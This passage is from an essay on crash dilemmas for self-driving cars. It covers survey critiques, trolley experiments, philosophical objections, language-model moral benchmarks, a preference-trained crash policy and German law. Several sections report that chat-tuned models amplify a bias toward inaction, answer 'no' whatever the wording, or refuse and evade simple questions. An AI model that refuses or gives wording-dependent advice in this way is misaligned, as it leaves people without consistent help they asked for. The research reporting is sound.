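The equal option might have been popular only because its wording didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore asked another 843 Americans whether a car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 participants chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether it would have to swerve, while the other also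 considered personal features such as age and gender. Nearly 90% chose the car that ignored personal features.

Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people wanted to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the survey, replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They accept that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results, but point out that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves, because the two outcomes in every dilemma also differed in some other respect. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the data. They also object to the wording of the new option, because "treat the lives of children and elderly people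 equally" sounds kinder than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which describes the same policy. On half of the questions, support for equality was at least 16 percentage points lower with the second study's less flattering wording. However, the second study also recruited its participants differently, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

Awad and colleagues then reported previously unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after the thirteen dilemmas. Each of the nine factors had its own slider, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. The reply covers 585,531 people who moved at least one slider. The table compares the three methods on six factors. Its middle column uses the second study's wording for gender, fitness, status and law, and the first study's for age and number.

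| Factor | Paired dilemmas in the Moral Machine | Direct questions with an equal option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women, weakly | 92.6% equal | Equality most common |
| Fitness | The fitter, weakly | 88.8% equal | Equality most common |
| Social status | Executives | 84.7% equal | Equality most common |
| Age | The young, strongly | About 80% equal | The young |
| Law | Those crossing legally | 53.1% favoured the law-abiding | Those crossing legally |
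| Number | The larger group | The larger group | The larger group |

The website set each slider in advance to match the visitor's earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards repeating them. About two thirds of these visitors left at least one slider where the website had put it. To check for this effect, the researchers plotted only the sliders that people had moved, and found a similar pattern.

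All three methods support saving the larger group, and the preference for executives disappears once people can reject it. Awad and colleagues concede that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on. The findings on age conflict, so a lawmaker who wanted to follow public opinion would reach opposite conclusions depending on which researchers she asked. The reply allows that people's preferences about age may be fragmented and unsettled. If so, the public has no view on age for a survey to discover, and the method partly creates the view it reports.

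### Electric shocks for mice and people

People may also not mean what they say in surveys. Bauman and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, doubted that findings from trolley dilemmas would hold outside the experiments. They argued that the dilemmas amuse people instead of sobering them, don't resemble the moral situations people encounter, and may not engage the same psychological processes as those situations.

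Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). They gave students ten hypothetical dilemmas online, and one or two weeks later 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never actually delivered a shock. Another 83 students answered the same ten dilemmas and then only read a description of the mouse dilemma.

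In the laboratory, 16% of students did not press the button, while 34% of those who only imagined the situation said they would not. Students who had favoured sacrificing one to save several in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the imaginary button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no connection). For the real button, the odds ratio was 1.35, and that link could easily be due to chance. However, students who had favoured sacrifice decided with less doubt and discomfort.

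The experiment doesn't show that hypothetical answers predict nothing about behaviour, or even that the link was weaker in the laboratory than on paper. The published statistics for the real button imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.66 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, replied to critics that their test had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one on paper, but an interval that wide makes the result look less decisive. Participants were also, on average, 55% sure that no mouse would get a shock. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the 12 who were certain didn't change the main results.

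Results also vary with what is at stake and who is choosing. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, cite an experiment that put real meals for orphans at stake instead of shocks. In that experiment, 80% of British participants and 49% of Chinese participants redirected the loss.

Later experiments found more of a connection between people's answers and their behaviour. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues report two studies in which 794 people faced a similar choice with human victims. Two volunteers working with the researchers would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to a third, and this time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted behaviour "moderately", according to the paper's abstract. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about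 morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "very modest".

When participants faced the choice again after watching the shocks, about a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. This is the most useful result for thinking about cars. One participant said they had deliberately reversed their first choice. Others said that two people suffering together at least had each other, or that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Bostyn adds that a participant's first decision didn't predict the second. This can be true even though most people didn't switch, as long as one option was much more popular. If four in five people picked it each time, regardless of their earlier choice, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% would switch.

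Visitors to the Moral Machine judge each crash as if it were the only one. A selection rule would apply the same choice to every similar crash, and if it always favoured the same kind of person, everyone else would keep bearing the harm. People who would accept the choice once might well reject the rule, for the same reason that participants changed their minds about the shocks.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), the economist David Dickinson retested 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. The tracks now held other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and those participants lost the bonuses that the trolley hit in one randomly chosen scenario. People who had consistently minimised deaths before were more likely to consistently minimise lost bonuses, and those who had let the trolley hit the larger number were more likely to do so again.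 A dollar is a small stake, though. Dickinson also classifies leaving the lever alone as immoral when five bonuses are on the main track and one is on the side track, although Thomson came to think that a bystander must leave the lever alone when lives are at stake.

These experiments suggest that hypothetical answers only weakly predict what people would do at a switch. That matters less for the template claim than it may seem, because a carmaker needs to know how people will react when they read that its car has killed someone, not whether a customer would press a button in a laboratory. None of the experiments measured that reaction. The survey's creators wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet record real consumer choices, so their case for predicting acceptance also depended on stated preferences.

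People often behave worse than they think they should, so a poor match between their answers and their behaviour isn't evidence that the answers are morally wrong. A student who froze in front of the mice may still have given the right answer on the questionnaire.

### Königs's argument for distrusting case intuitions

Whether the answers are good evidence of what is right is a question for philosophers. Peter Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, thinks they aren't, and bases his argument on the trolley problem itself. He treats it as a paradox, in which each of these steps seems plausible:

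1. It is permissible to turn the trolley onto one person to save five.
2. It is wrong to push a man off the footbridge to save five.
3. So the permissibility of killing one to save five differs between the two cases.
4. The two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally.
5. If two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally, killing one to save five is permissible in both or in neither.
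6. So its permissibility does not differ between the two cases.

Steps 3 and 6 contradict each other. Steps 1 and 2 are intuitions about particular cases, while step 4 is a more general judgement about which kinds of difference matter. Philosophers often state the trolley problem as the search for the morally relevant difference between the cases, which assumes that there is one. Königs prefers to state it as a paradox because this allows for some of our intuitions being mistaken.

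An optimistic solution, in his terms, rejects step 4. To defend one, a philosopher has to find the principle that explains our intuitions and then show that it is plausible in its own right. If our reactions turned out to depend on the victims' hair colour, we would distrust the reactions rather than conclude that hair colour matters. Kamm, who relies on intuitions about cases more than most philosophers, agrees that a principle needs this independent support.

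Königs grants that an optimistic solution would be useful to people who design cars. He thinks they couldn't apply the verdict on a trolley dilemma directly to a crash dilemma, because the two differ in too many relevant ways, but they could reject a principle for cars if it gave the wrong answer about trolleys. And if the distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it explained our intuitions, it would be odd for it not to matter for cars too. So far he agrees with Keeling.

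Nobody has found such a solution in more than fifty years, because someone has produced a counterexample to every proposal. Joshua Greene and his colleagues added to the difficulty when they found that most people object to pushing the heavy man off the footbridge, but that a majority would use a switch to open a trapdoor under him and drop him onto the track. In both versions, the man dies and his body stops the trolley. Königs doubts that we would consider the cause of this difference in people's reactions morally important once we knew what it was. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) found that physical force affected people's judgements in Eastern, Southern and Western countries, not only among Americans.

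He therefore favours a pessimistic solution, which gives up the case intuitions and with them step 3. Crash dilemmas are similar enough to trolley dilemmas that he also distrusts our intuitions about them, including the millions collected by the Moral Machine, until someone shows that they are reliable. He thinks crash rules should rest on more general judgements, such as that killing a person is worse than injuring one, and that people who travel by car should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians. He also accepts Hübner and White's idea that people who are not involved in traffic have a stronger claim to safety.

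The trapdoor finding is good evidence that physical contact affects many people's judgements when it probably shouldn't. It is weaker evidence against trolley intuitions in general. Kamm objects to toppling the man even when a button does it, so the finding gives her no reason to distrust her intuitions. It also doesn't undermine the judgement that a surgeon may not kill a patient for his organs. Someone who decided that the footbridge case was like the bystander's switch case would still need a reason to forbid that killing, and most people are surer that it is wrong than of any principle that might explain why.

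Königs considers the objection that our intuitions go wrong only because trolley dilemmas are so simplified, so we might judge realistic crashes better. He replies that nobody has shown that simplification is the cause, and that researchers would probably simplify crash dilemmas too, as the Moral Machine's designers did. He adds that people reason badly about the complications of real crashes, such as risk and the need to anticipate other drivers.

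His point about risk is convincing, but added detail doesn't always make a case harder to judge. Learning that the people in front of Kauppinen's truck were racing makes the case more complicated but easier to judge. Leaving out who created the danger may well distort people's answers to simple dilemmas, and researchers could include that information without adding probabilities.

Another objection is that general judgements only summarise our intuitions about particular cases. Perhaps we believe that hair colour is irrelevant because we have considered many cases in which it made no difference. If so, anyone who relies on general judgements is still relying on the intuitions that Königs wants to avoid. He replies that even then, only a tiny fraction of those cases would involve sacrificing one person for several, so errors in our intuitions about them would hardly affect our general judgements.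 He also points out that our general judgements conflict with our intuitions about trolleys, so they can't simply be summaries of those intuitions.

This reply works for a judgement as broad as the one about hair colour, but less well for the narrower principles a carmaker would need. Königs illustrates the distinction between involved and uninvolved people with someone sitting in a pavement café, and it is hard to see what makes the distinction attractive apart from our reaction to imagining a car swerving into the café. Judgements about cases are also needed when principles conflict. If five people are in the road and one is in the café, a carmaker has to know whether the five lives outweigh the one person's stronger claim. Königs admits that applying his principles takes skill and judgement, and much of that judgement will be about particular cases.

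General judgements can be distorted too. Bigman and Gray asked people about policies rather than individual crashes, so their evidence is close to the kind Königs prefers. Their participants rejected discrimination by gender and status, as he would presumably hope. Yet support for equal treatment may have shifted with the wording, which is as morally irrelevant as the trapdoor. It therefore seems better to treat both kinds of judgement as fallible and check them against each other. The millions of clicks in favour of executives then count for very little, because hardly anyone endorses the general principle behind them. The preference for saving more people still counts, though the café and surgeon cases show that it has limits.

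### Public preference and moral permission

In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the philosopher John Harris rejects the use of public preferences to justify how self-driving cars choose whom to spare. As he reconstructs the argument, researchers find out what the public would prefer, present this as public agreement, treat the agreement as moral permission, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and sacrifice others. He thinks every step fails. He argues that a policy on who lives and who dies requires deliberation and must be subject to the law, and that no survey can make it permissible to program a car to target people.

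Deliberation differs from a survey because participants have to hear objections. Someone who clicks to spare an executive over a homeless man never has to explain the choice to the homeless man, or to a lawyer who asks how the rule would fit with laws against discrimination. The sliders were a very small step towards deliberation, because they showed visitors a preference the website had inferred from their choices and let them correct it. That was enough to remove the preference for high status. Nobody knows how an afternoon of deliberation would affect the preference for the young.

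The ban on targeting is harder to apply. It clearly covers software that identifies old people in order to hit them instead of children. It less clearly covers a car that swerves to avoid five pedestrians and hits a sixth, whom it would also have avoided if possible. Foot's distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it suggests that this isn't targeting. Harris could reply that once engineers have programmed thousands of cars to swerve this way, the company is planning to direct the harm to the lone pedestrian. But braking in lane also directs the harm to someone, and Harris would need to explain why that is different.

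In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and the survey's other creators say that policymakers would benefit from knowing what citizens prefer, and that it is important to anticipate which deaths would offend the public and derail the industry. They don't propose a vote there or claim the authority that Harris accuses them of claiming. Harris's objection has little force against research with that purpose, since a legislature can deliberate better if it knows what people think. It has much more force against the voting system that three of the survey's creators proposed in 2017.

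Even if regulators treat the survey data only as advice, they have to decide which preferences to follow. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers are extremely unlikely to propose discriminating by social status, and clearly don't regret this. German experts ruled out discrimination by personal features in 2017, before the survey's results appeared. A regulator who rejects the preference for sparing executives as unfair, but takes the preference for sparing children seriously, is relying on a view about fairness that she didn't get from the survey. She may have good reasons for that view, and she would have to use them to justify her decision to an old man's family.

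## Trolley dilemmas as tests and training data for machines

Like the regulator reading the survey, a researcher who tests a machine with dilemmas must decide which answers to count as right before she can score it, because the dilemmas don't come with correct answers. Researchers have nevertheless used dilemmas to test cars and other machines. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, by 2022 performance on dilemmas was the most popular measure of whether an artificial system behaves ethically.

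### What a benchmark needs

A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric, which researchers use to compare systems on a task. ImageNet, for example, is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program's score is the percentage of test photographs it labels correctly. The score is meaningful because people can look at a photograph and agree that it shows a dog. If researchers can't check the right answer directly, they need a stand-in and some reason to think it tracks what they care about. A written driving test is a stand-in for safe driving, and an examiner could compare scores with people's later accident records.

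In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that trolley dilemmas have no agreed answer and provide no good substitute for one. Using the Moral Machine as a benchmark measures how closely a system's choices match the average respondent's, which substitutes public opinion for the moral facts. LaCroix calls using dilemmas to validate machines a category mistake, because a dilemma "has no clear solution by design". In his view, philosophers who compare such cases can conclude only that if you have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains why.

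He is right about why philosophers invented the cases, but they may also be useful for other purposes. Climate scientists, for example, now study past weather using logbooks that ships' captains kept for navigation.

His claim that dilemmas have no right answers is more doubtful. A problem can be hard by design and still have a solution. The trolley problem also depends on some easy verdicts, such as that Thomson's surgeon must not operate. A machine that advised him to operate would fail a reasonable test, even though philosophers still disagree about why he must not.

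Other cases are much less suitable. Thomson judged turning the trolley permissible in 1985 but wrong in 2008, so a researcher who used her answers would have had to change the label. LaCroix grants that dilemmas could validate a machine if we had already established that some theory, such as utilitarianism, was correct. But a utilitarian thinks these cases have right answers now, even if nobody has established the theory, so LaCroix can't deny that they do without taking a side in ethics himself. He could make the weaker claim that nobody has a full set of answers that people with different moral theories would accept. That claim is enough to rule out presenting a score on such dilemmas as a neutral measure of how ethical a machine is.

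### Testing for agreement or consistency

A researcher can avoid the objection by claiming to measure something other than rightness. LaCroix notes that an anti-realist, who denies that there are objective moral facts, might therefore think survey answers are the best measure available. He grants this point but objects that researchers often measure opinion and present the result as ethics. He worries that a company could then advertise a car as ethical because it did well on a set of trolley cases.

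Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that agreement is worth measuring for its own sake. He thinks that before we let an automated bus carry passengers, we need to know whether it reliably behaves as a moral person would, not whether it understands morality. One of his ten criteria is "moral concordance", or how consistently a system's behaviour fits widely accepted principles and norms. This is a sensible standard, but a test of it should consist largely of easy cases on which most people agree, such as whether a bus driver may abandon an injured passenger. Dilemmas are unsuitable as the main test because philosophers construct them so that accepted principles conflict.

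Researchers can test a model's consistency without a list of correct answers. If the model recommends pulling the lever under one wording of a question and leaving it alone under an equivalent wording, at least one recommendation is wrong. The researchers only have to make sure that the two wordings are equivalent.

### Matching human answers in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues measured agreement using 460 short dilemmas they wrote about a self-driving car with failed brakes. They translated the dilemmas into 107 languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 language models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Meta's Llama. To make the model choose, each prompt included the start of its answer, up to the words "it should save".

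The researchers calculated how often each model spared humans over pets, the larger group over the smaller, and so on for six of the Moral Machine's factors. They then measured the distance between these six proportions and the human ones:

misalignment = √Σ(hᵢ − mᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the human proportion for factor i and mᵢ is the model's. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and the maximum is √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama, scored below 0.6.

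Jin and colleagues say that their human data describe what people answered, not what machines should do, so LaCroix's complaint about mislabelling hardly applies to them. It is still unclear why anyone should want a low score. People spared the young about three times out of four, so a model that always spares the young and a model that ignores age are both about 0.25 away from them on age, despite following very different policies. To match people exactly, a model would have to sacrifice the young in about a quarter of cases. It would also have to favour executives, which most people reject when they can choose equal treatment.

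The models' answers varied with the language of the question. Llama 3.1 70B, which had one of the three lowest scores overall, scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish. It always spared humans over pets in most languages, but not in some others, including Georgian and Filipino. Translation errors may explain some of this variation. The researchers found little sign that models matched people less closely in less widely spoken languages.

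They also tested five paraphrases of each prompt on two Llama models in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases, compared with 37.5% expected from five coin tosses. The models' answers were therefore far from random, but rewording still mattered in about a quarter of cases.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

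### Models that answer "no" to both questions

A 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that models tend to answer "no" however a question is worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. That person could ask a chatbot whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

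*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. The models and the people answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, which the researchers call an amplified omission bias. In a later experiment with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the models.

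Changing advice when only the wording changes is a fault on any moral theory. Favouring inaction is harder to classify as a fault, because someone who agrees with Foot that killing is worse than letting die would want an adviser to be more reluctant to recommend killing. But Foot's distinction can't explain all of this preference, since the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. According to 404 Media, they chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

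The researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly, whereas the untuned version and one tuned on psychology experiments did not. This suggests that companies may introduce the biases while trying to make chatbots behave well, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

### One dilemma in four wordings

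Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put the lever and footbridge dilemmas to two OpenAI models, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never to pushing the man. o1-mini, a "reasoning" model designed to work through a problem before answering, answered "yes" to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and to pushing the man 40.1% of the time. They concluded that reasoning had made the models more utilitarian.

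Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four models and varied the wording. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" One variation described the scene, another asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", and a third reversed the order of "yes" and "no". The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for some of these combinations, each based on 100 requests.

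| Model | Lever, original | Lever, described | Lever, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 |

Apart from the 14% that said "yes", most of GPT-4o's answers were refusals or evasions, so the low figure didn't reflect a principled objection to pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes the refusals and evasions to the words "Should I", which ask for advice. But GPT-4o answered "yes" every time when the prompt included the full scene. If that version kept the words "Should I", as he describes it, they can't be the whole explanation.

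He also treats the wordings as equivalent, but "should" and "permissible" mean different things. In 1985 Thomson held that the bystander may turn the trolley, not that he must. A model could therefore call an act permissible and decline to recommend it without contradicting itself. GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing the man in 92% of trials when asked whether it was permissible, but almost never when asked what to do. This is weak evidence that the model draws Thomson's distinction, because it also answered "yes" about the lever when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

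The same version of GPT-4o also gave different results on different dates, answering "yes" to the original lever prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later.

### Separating a judgement from the form of the answer

These results might suggest that models have no stable moral stance to measure. Huang (2026) tested this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials.

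When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it might be endorsing the action, favouring the word "yes", or favouring the option printed first. Huang therefore asked whether the model approved and whether it opposed, printed the options in both orders, and also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses a sacrifice when "yes" expresses endorsement, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

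stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋.

If p₊ is 0.6 and p₋ is 0.2, the stance is −0.2, slightly against the sacrifice, and the pull towards "yes" is 0.4. Someone who asked only whether the model approved would have reported 60% support.

Every configuration showed at least one effect of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off had the largest gap between paired questions, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this gap, and the order of the options accounted for the rest. GPT-5.6-Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, had a gap of −0.08 but a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, regardless of how the options were labelled. A researcher who tested only by reversing the question would have rejected Sonnet but accepted Luna despite this bias.

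Huang also found that models' judgments were more stable than their yes-or-no answers suggest. When models rated each course of action on a numerical scale, 24 equivalent versions of the rating question gave similar results. When they wrote out a decision freely and another model classified it, the results correlated strongly with the ratings (median 0.87). A test can therefore recover a fairly stable stance on these dilemmas, but researchers would still need a moral argument to judge whether that stance is good.

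They would also need evidence that the model acts on it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites several studies that found a "value-action gap" between the values models state and those their actions express. A trolley item also identifies the moral choice, lists the options and stipulates what will follow, so the model does not have to work these out. A model that does well on every dilemma could still, when handling insurance claims, fail to notice for itself that a routine step would leave a sick person without cover.

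### A driving policy trained on dilemmas

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used dilemmas to train a machine as well as to test it. Their system is meant to take over from a self-driving car's ordinary software when braking can't prevent a collision. It then chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. Its input is 40 numbers, including the car's speed and lane position, the number of passengers, and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

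The system learns by trying to maximise a reward. In the default set-up, 30% of the weight goes to built-in safety constraints and 70% to a score learned from human preferences. To produce that score, the researchers showed people pairs of possible outcomes and asked which was more ethically appropriate. They then fitted a model in which the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

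where R is the score. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Another algorithm gradually adjusts the driving policy towards choices with higher rewards.

The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. Each scenario called for a single choice based on the 40 numbers, with no driving, even in simulation. They marked the answers by two sets of rules. The "utilitarian" answer was whichever action hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course. The system learned the Kantian answer easily, but doing so didn't require it to tell one scenario from another, and the researchers treat this result only as a check that training worked.

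On the utilitarian scenarios, the system trained with human preferences chose correctly in 17 of 40 tests (42.5%). Trained without them, it peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people rewarded inaction and self-sacrifice rather than saving the most lives, and that the system had learned ethics as people practise it.

The evidence for this is weak. Only two people supplied the preferences, as the researchers acknowledge. Swerving left was the correct utilitarian answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so a system that always swerved left would have scored 50% on the full set. The system trained on preferences never swerved left. Reluctance to act could explain why it often stayed on course, but not why it would swerve right and never left. Overfitting to noise in the preferences, which the researchers mention when describing the training data, seems a likelier explanation. It is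 also odd to fault the system for sacrificing the passengers, because the utilitarian rule counts only pedestrians.

### Which objections apply to the Ethical Decision Head

LaCroix's objection only partly applies. Because the researchers stipulated the correct answers, they can legitimately measure how often the system follows their rules, but they can't infer from this that it drives ethically. The rules are also poor versions of the theories they are named after. The utilitarian rule is simplistic, and the Kantian rule would keep a car on course even if the next lane were empty.

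Davnall's objection applies more directly. The software has outputs for braking and accelerating, but the researchers blocked both, reasoning that the system takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision. Braking could still make the collision much less severe, but the system can't learn this.

JafariNaimi would want the system to learn to avoid the situation, but it can't do that either, because each scenario begins when a crash is already unavoidable. The researchers eventually want to use the system for decisions that unfold over several steps. If they included the seconds before the emergency and restored the brakes, it might learn to slow down near a crossing, but it would then do much the same job as software that plans every path by risk. The listed inputs don't include who created the danger, so the system couldn't apply Kauppinen's idea of liability.

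The researchers turned trolley dilemmas into training data without much difficulty, which answers the objection that the dilemmas are useless for driving software that learns from data. But they still had to choose the scenarios, the raters and how much weight to give the raters' preferences. The preferences of two college students counted for 70% of the system's reward, and a company that put a system like this on the road would have to explain that choice to the family of anyone it hit.

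## What rule-makers have decided about unavoidable crashes

Legislators have let driverless cars onto public roads without a complete rule for choosing between harms in an unavoidable crash, but they have ruled out some of the possible choices. German law, for example, restricts how a driverless car may treat people when it can't avoid harm, and a company that wanted to sell a car there with something like the Ethical Decision Head would first need a permit. This approach fits neither of two opposite claims about crash dilemmas. The 2015 *MIT Technology Review* article claimed that carmakers had to solve them before self-driving cars could become widespread. Others think the question is pointless because cars will hardly ever face such a choice.

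### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister set up the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to write guidelines. Its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Four of its twenty rules deal directly with crash dilemmas:

- Rule 5: engineers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise, for example by making them drive defensively and restricting them to roads they can handle.
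- Rule 7: if harm is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8: a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can standardise it, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9: a car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and nobody may offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Those who help to generate the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

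Rule 9 of the German ethics commission's guidelines forbids a car to act on the preference for sparing the young that the Moral Machine experiment found. The commission's members had some difficulty even with Rule 7, which puts people's safety before property, because damage to property can injure people later, as when a car hits a road tanker or brings down a city's power supply. They kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. When the choice is between lives, they were less willing to accept a rule that is right only most of the time.

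The Commission drew its reason for Rule 8 from criminal law. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may find him not culpable. The court judges him afterwards, in light of his circumstances, and the Commission thought such judgements would be hard to turn into instructions written in advance.

The Commission also said that lawyers know crash dilemmas as the "trolley problem", citing a case that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951. In Welzel's case, a railway official diverts a runaway freight car away from a standing passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Kirchmair (2023) objects to the label in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Welzel wanted to know whether the official was culpable, and Josef Kohler had asked in 1915 whether a driver who steers his car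 into one person instead of others deserves punishment. Foot and Thomson were trying to explain a difference between two moral judgements. Someone writing software is neither judging culpability nor explaining moral judgements, so none of these writers' answers can simply become a rule for cars.

### Can a car reduce injuries without offsetting victims?

Rule 9 seems to contradict itself, because it permits programming a car to injure as few people as possible but forbids offsetting victims against one another. A car programmed this way will sometimes hit one person to avoid hitting several, which looks like offsetting victims.

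The Ethics Commission tried to reconcile the two by looking at when someone makes the decision. When a programmer writes a general rule, nobody knows whom it will harm. The members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people but lowers everyone's risk of infection. A programming rule could likewise be acceptable if it reduced the risk to every road user equally, because it would then have been in the victims' interest too. Yet the members refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency, and they classed any killing by a self-driving car as wrong.

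This doesn't remove the conflict, because a rule for emergencies takes effect only when a car follows it in one. The condition of equal benefit is also hard to meet. Suppose cars that always brake in their lane kill 60 people a year in the road and nobody on the pavement, while cars that steer towards the smaller group kill 30 in the road and 10 on the pavement. The second policy saves 20 lives, and most people would be safer under it. But a child who plays on the pavement and never crosses the road would be in more danger, so the policy fails the Commission's test.

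A narrower reading could make Rule 9 consistent. Under this reading, programmers could make collisions rarer and milder, and perhaps choose among people already in the car's path, but they could not send the car towards someone who was safe. The members considered whether the number of deaths might decide the choice when several people are already in immediate danger, but they could not agree and recommended further study.

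The last sentence of Rule 9 raises the question of who counts as involved. Katznelson, in *The 21st Century Trolley*, suggests that passengers always help generate the risk, so the rule might put bystanders' lives ahead of theirs and lead to "suicidal cars". The Commission states in its explanation that nobody may oblige the user of a car to give up his life for others, which counts against that reading.

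The Commission's report describes a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead and can avoid endangering them only by driving over the cliff. The children would probably count as involved under either of Hübner and White's definitions, because they are in the road and in the car's path, but it would be strange to say that they generated the risk. If they didn't, Rule 9 seems to protect them, while the ban on compulsory self-sacrifice protects the passenger. The Commission used the example to express a different worry, that a programmer would be deciding about the death of someone who could have decided for himself if he had been driving.

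### From guidance to a condition for selling the car

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act came into force in July 2021. Section 1e requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give the highest priority to human life.
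3. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

The Act therefore requires the vehicle's technical equipment to follow part of the Commission's guidance. A 2022 ordinance, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces as amended in May 2026, adds that a manufacturer may not sell such a vehicle without a valid operating permit. The manufacturer must also demonstrate the vehicle's safety to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, using tests that can show it is safer than vehicles driven by people.

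Legislators left out the ban on offsetting victims and the sentence about uninvolved people. The ordinance partly addresses the second omission. It requires a car to avoid collisions if it can do so by emergency braking or swerving without endangering its occupants or anyone else. When a car could protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not rank those people's protection below the occupants'. Kirchmair reports that this provision is known as the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to the company's 2016 remarks about putting occupants first. The government prohibited an answer that a carmaker had announced, which is some evidence against calling the question idle.

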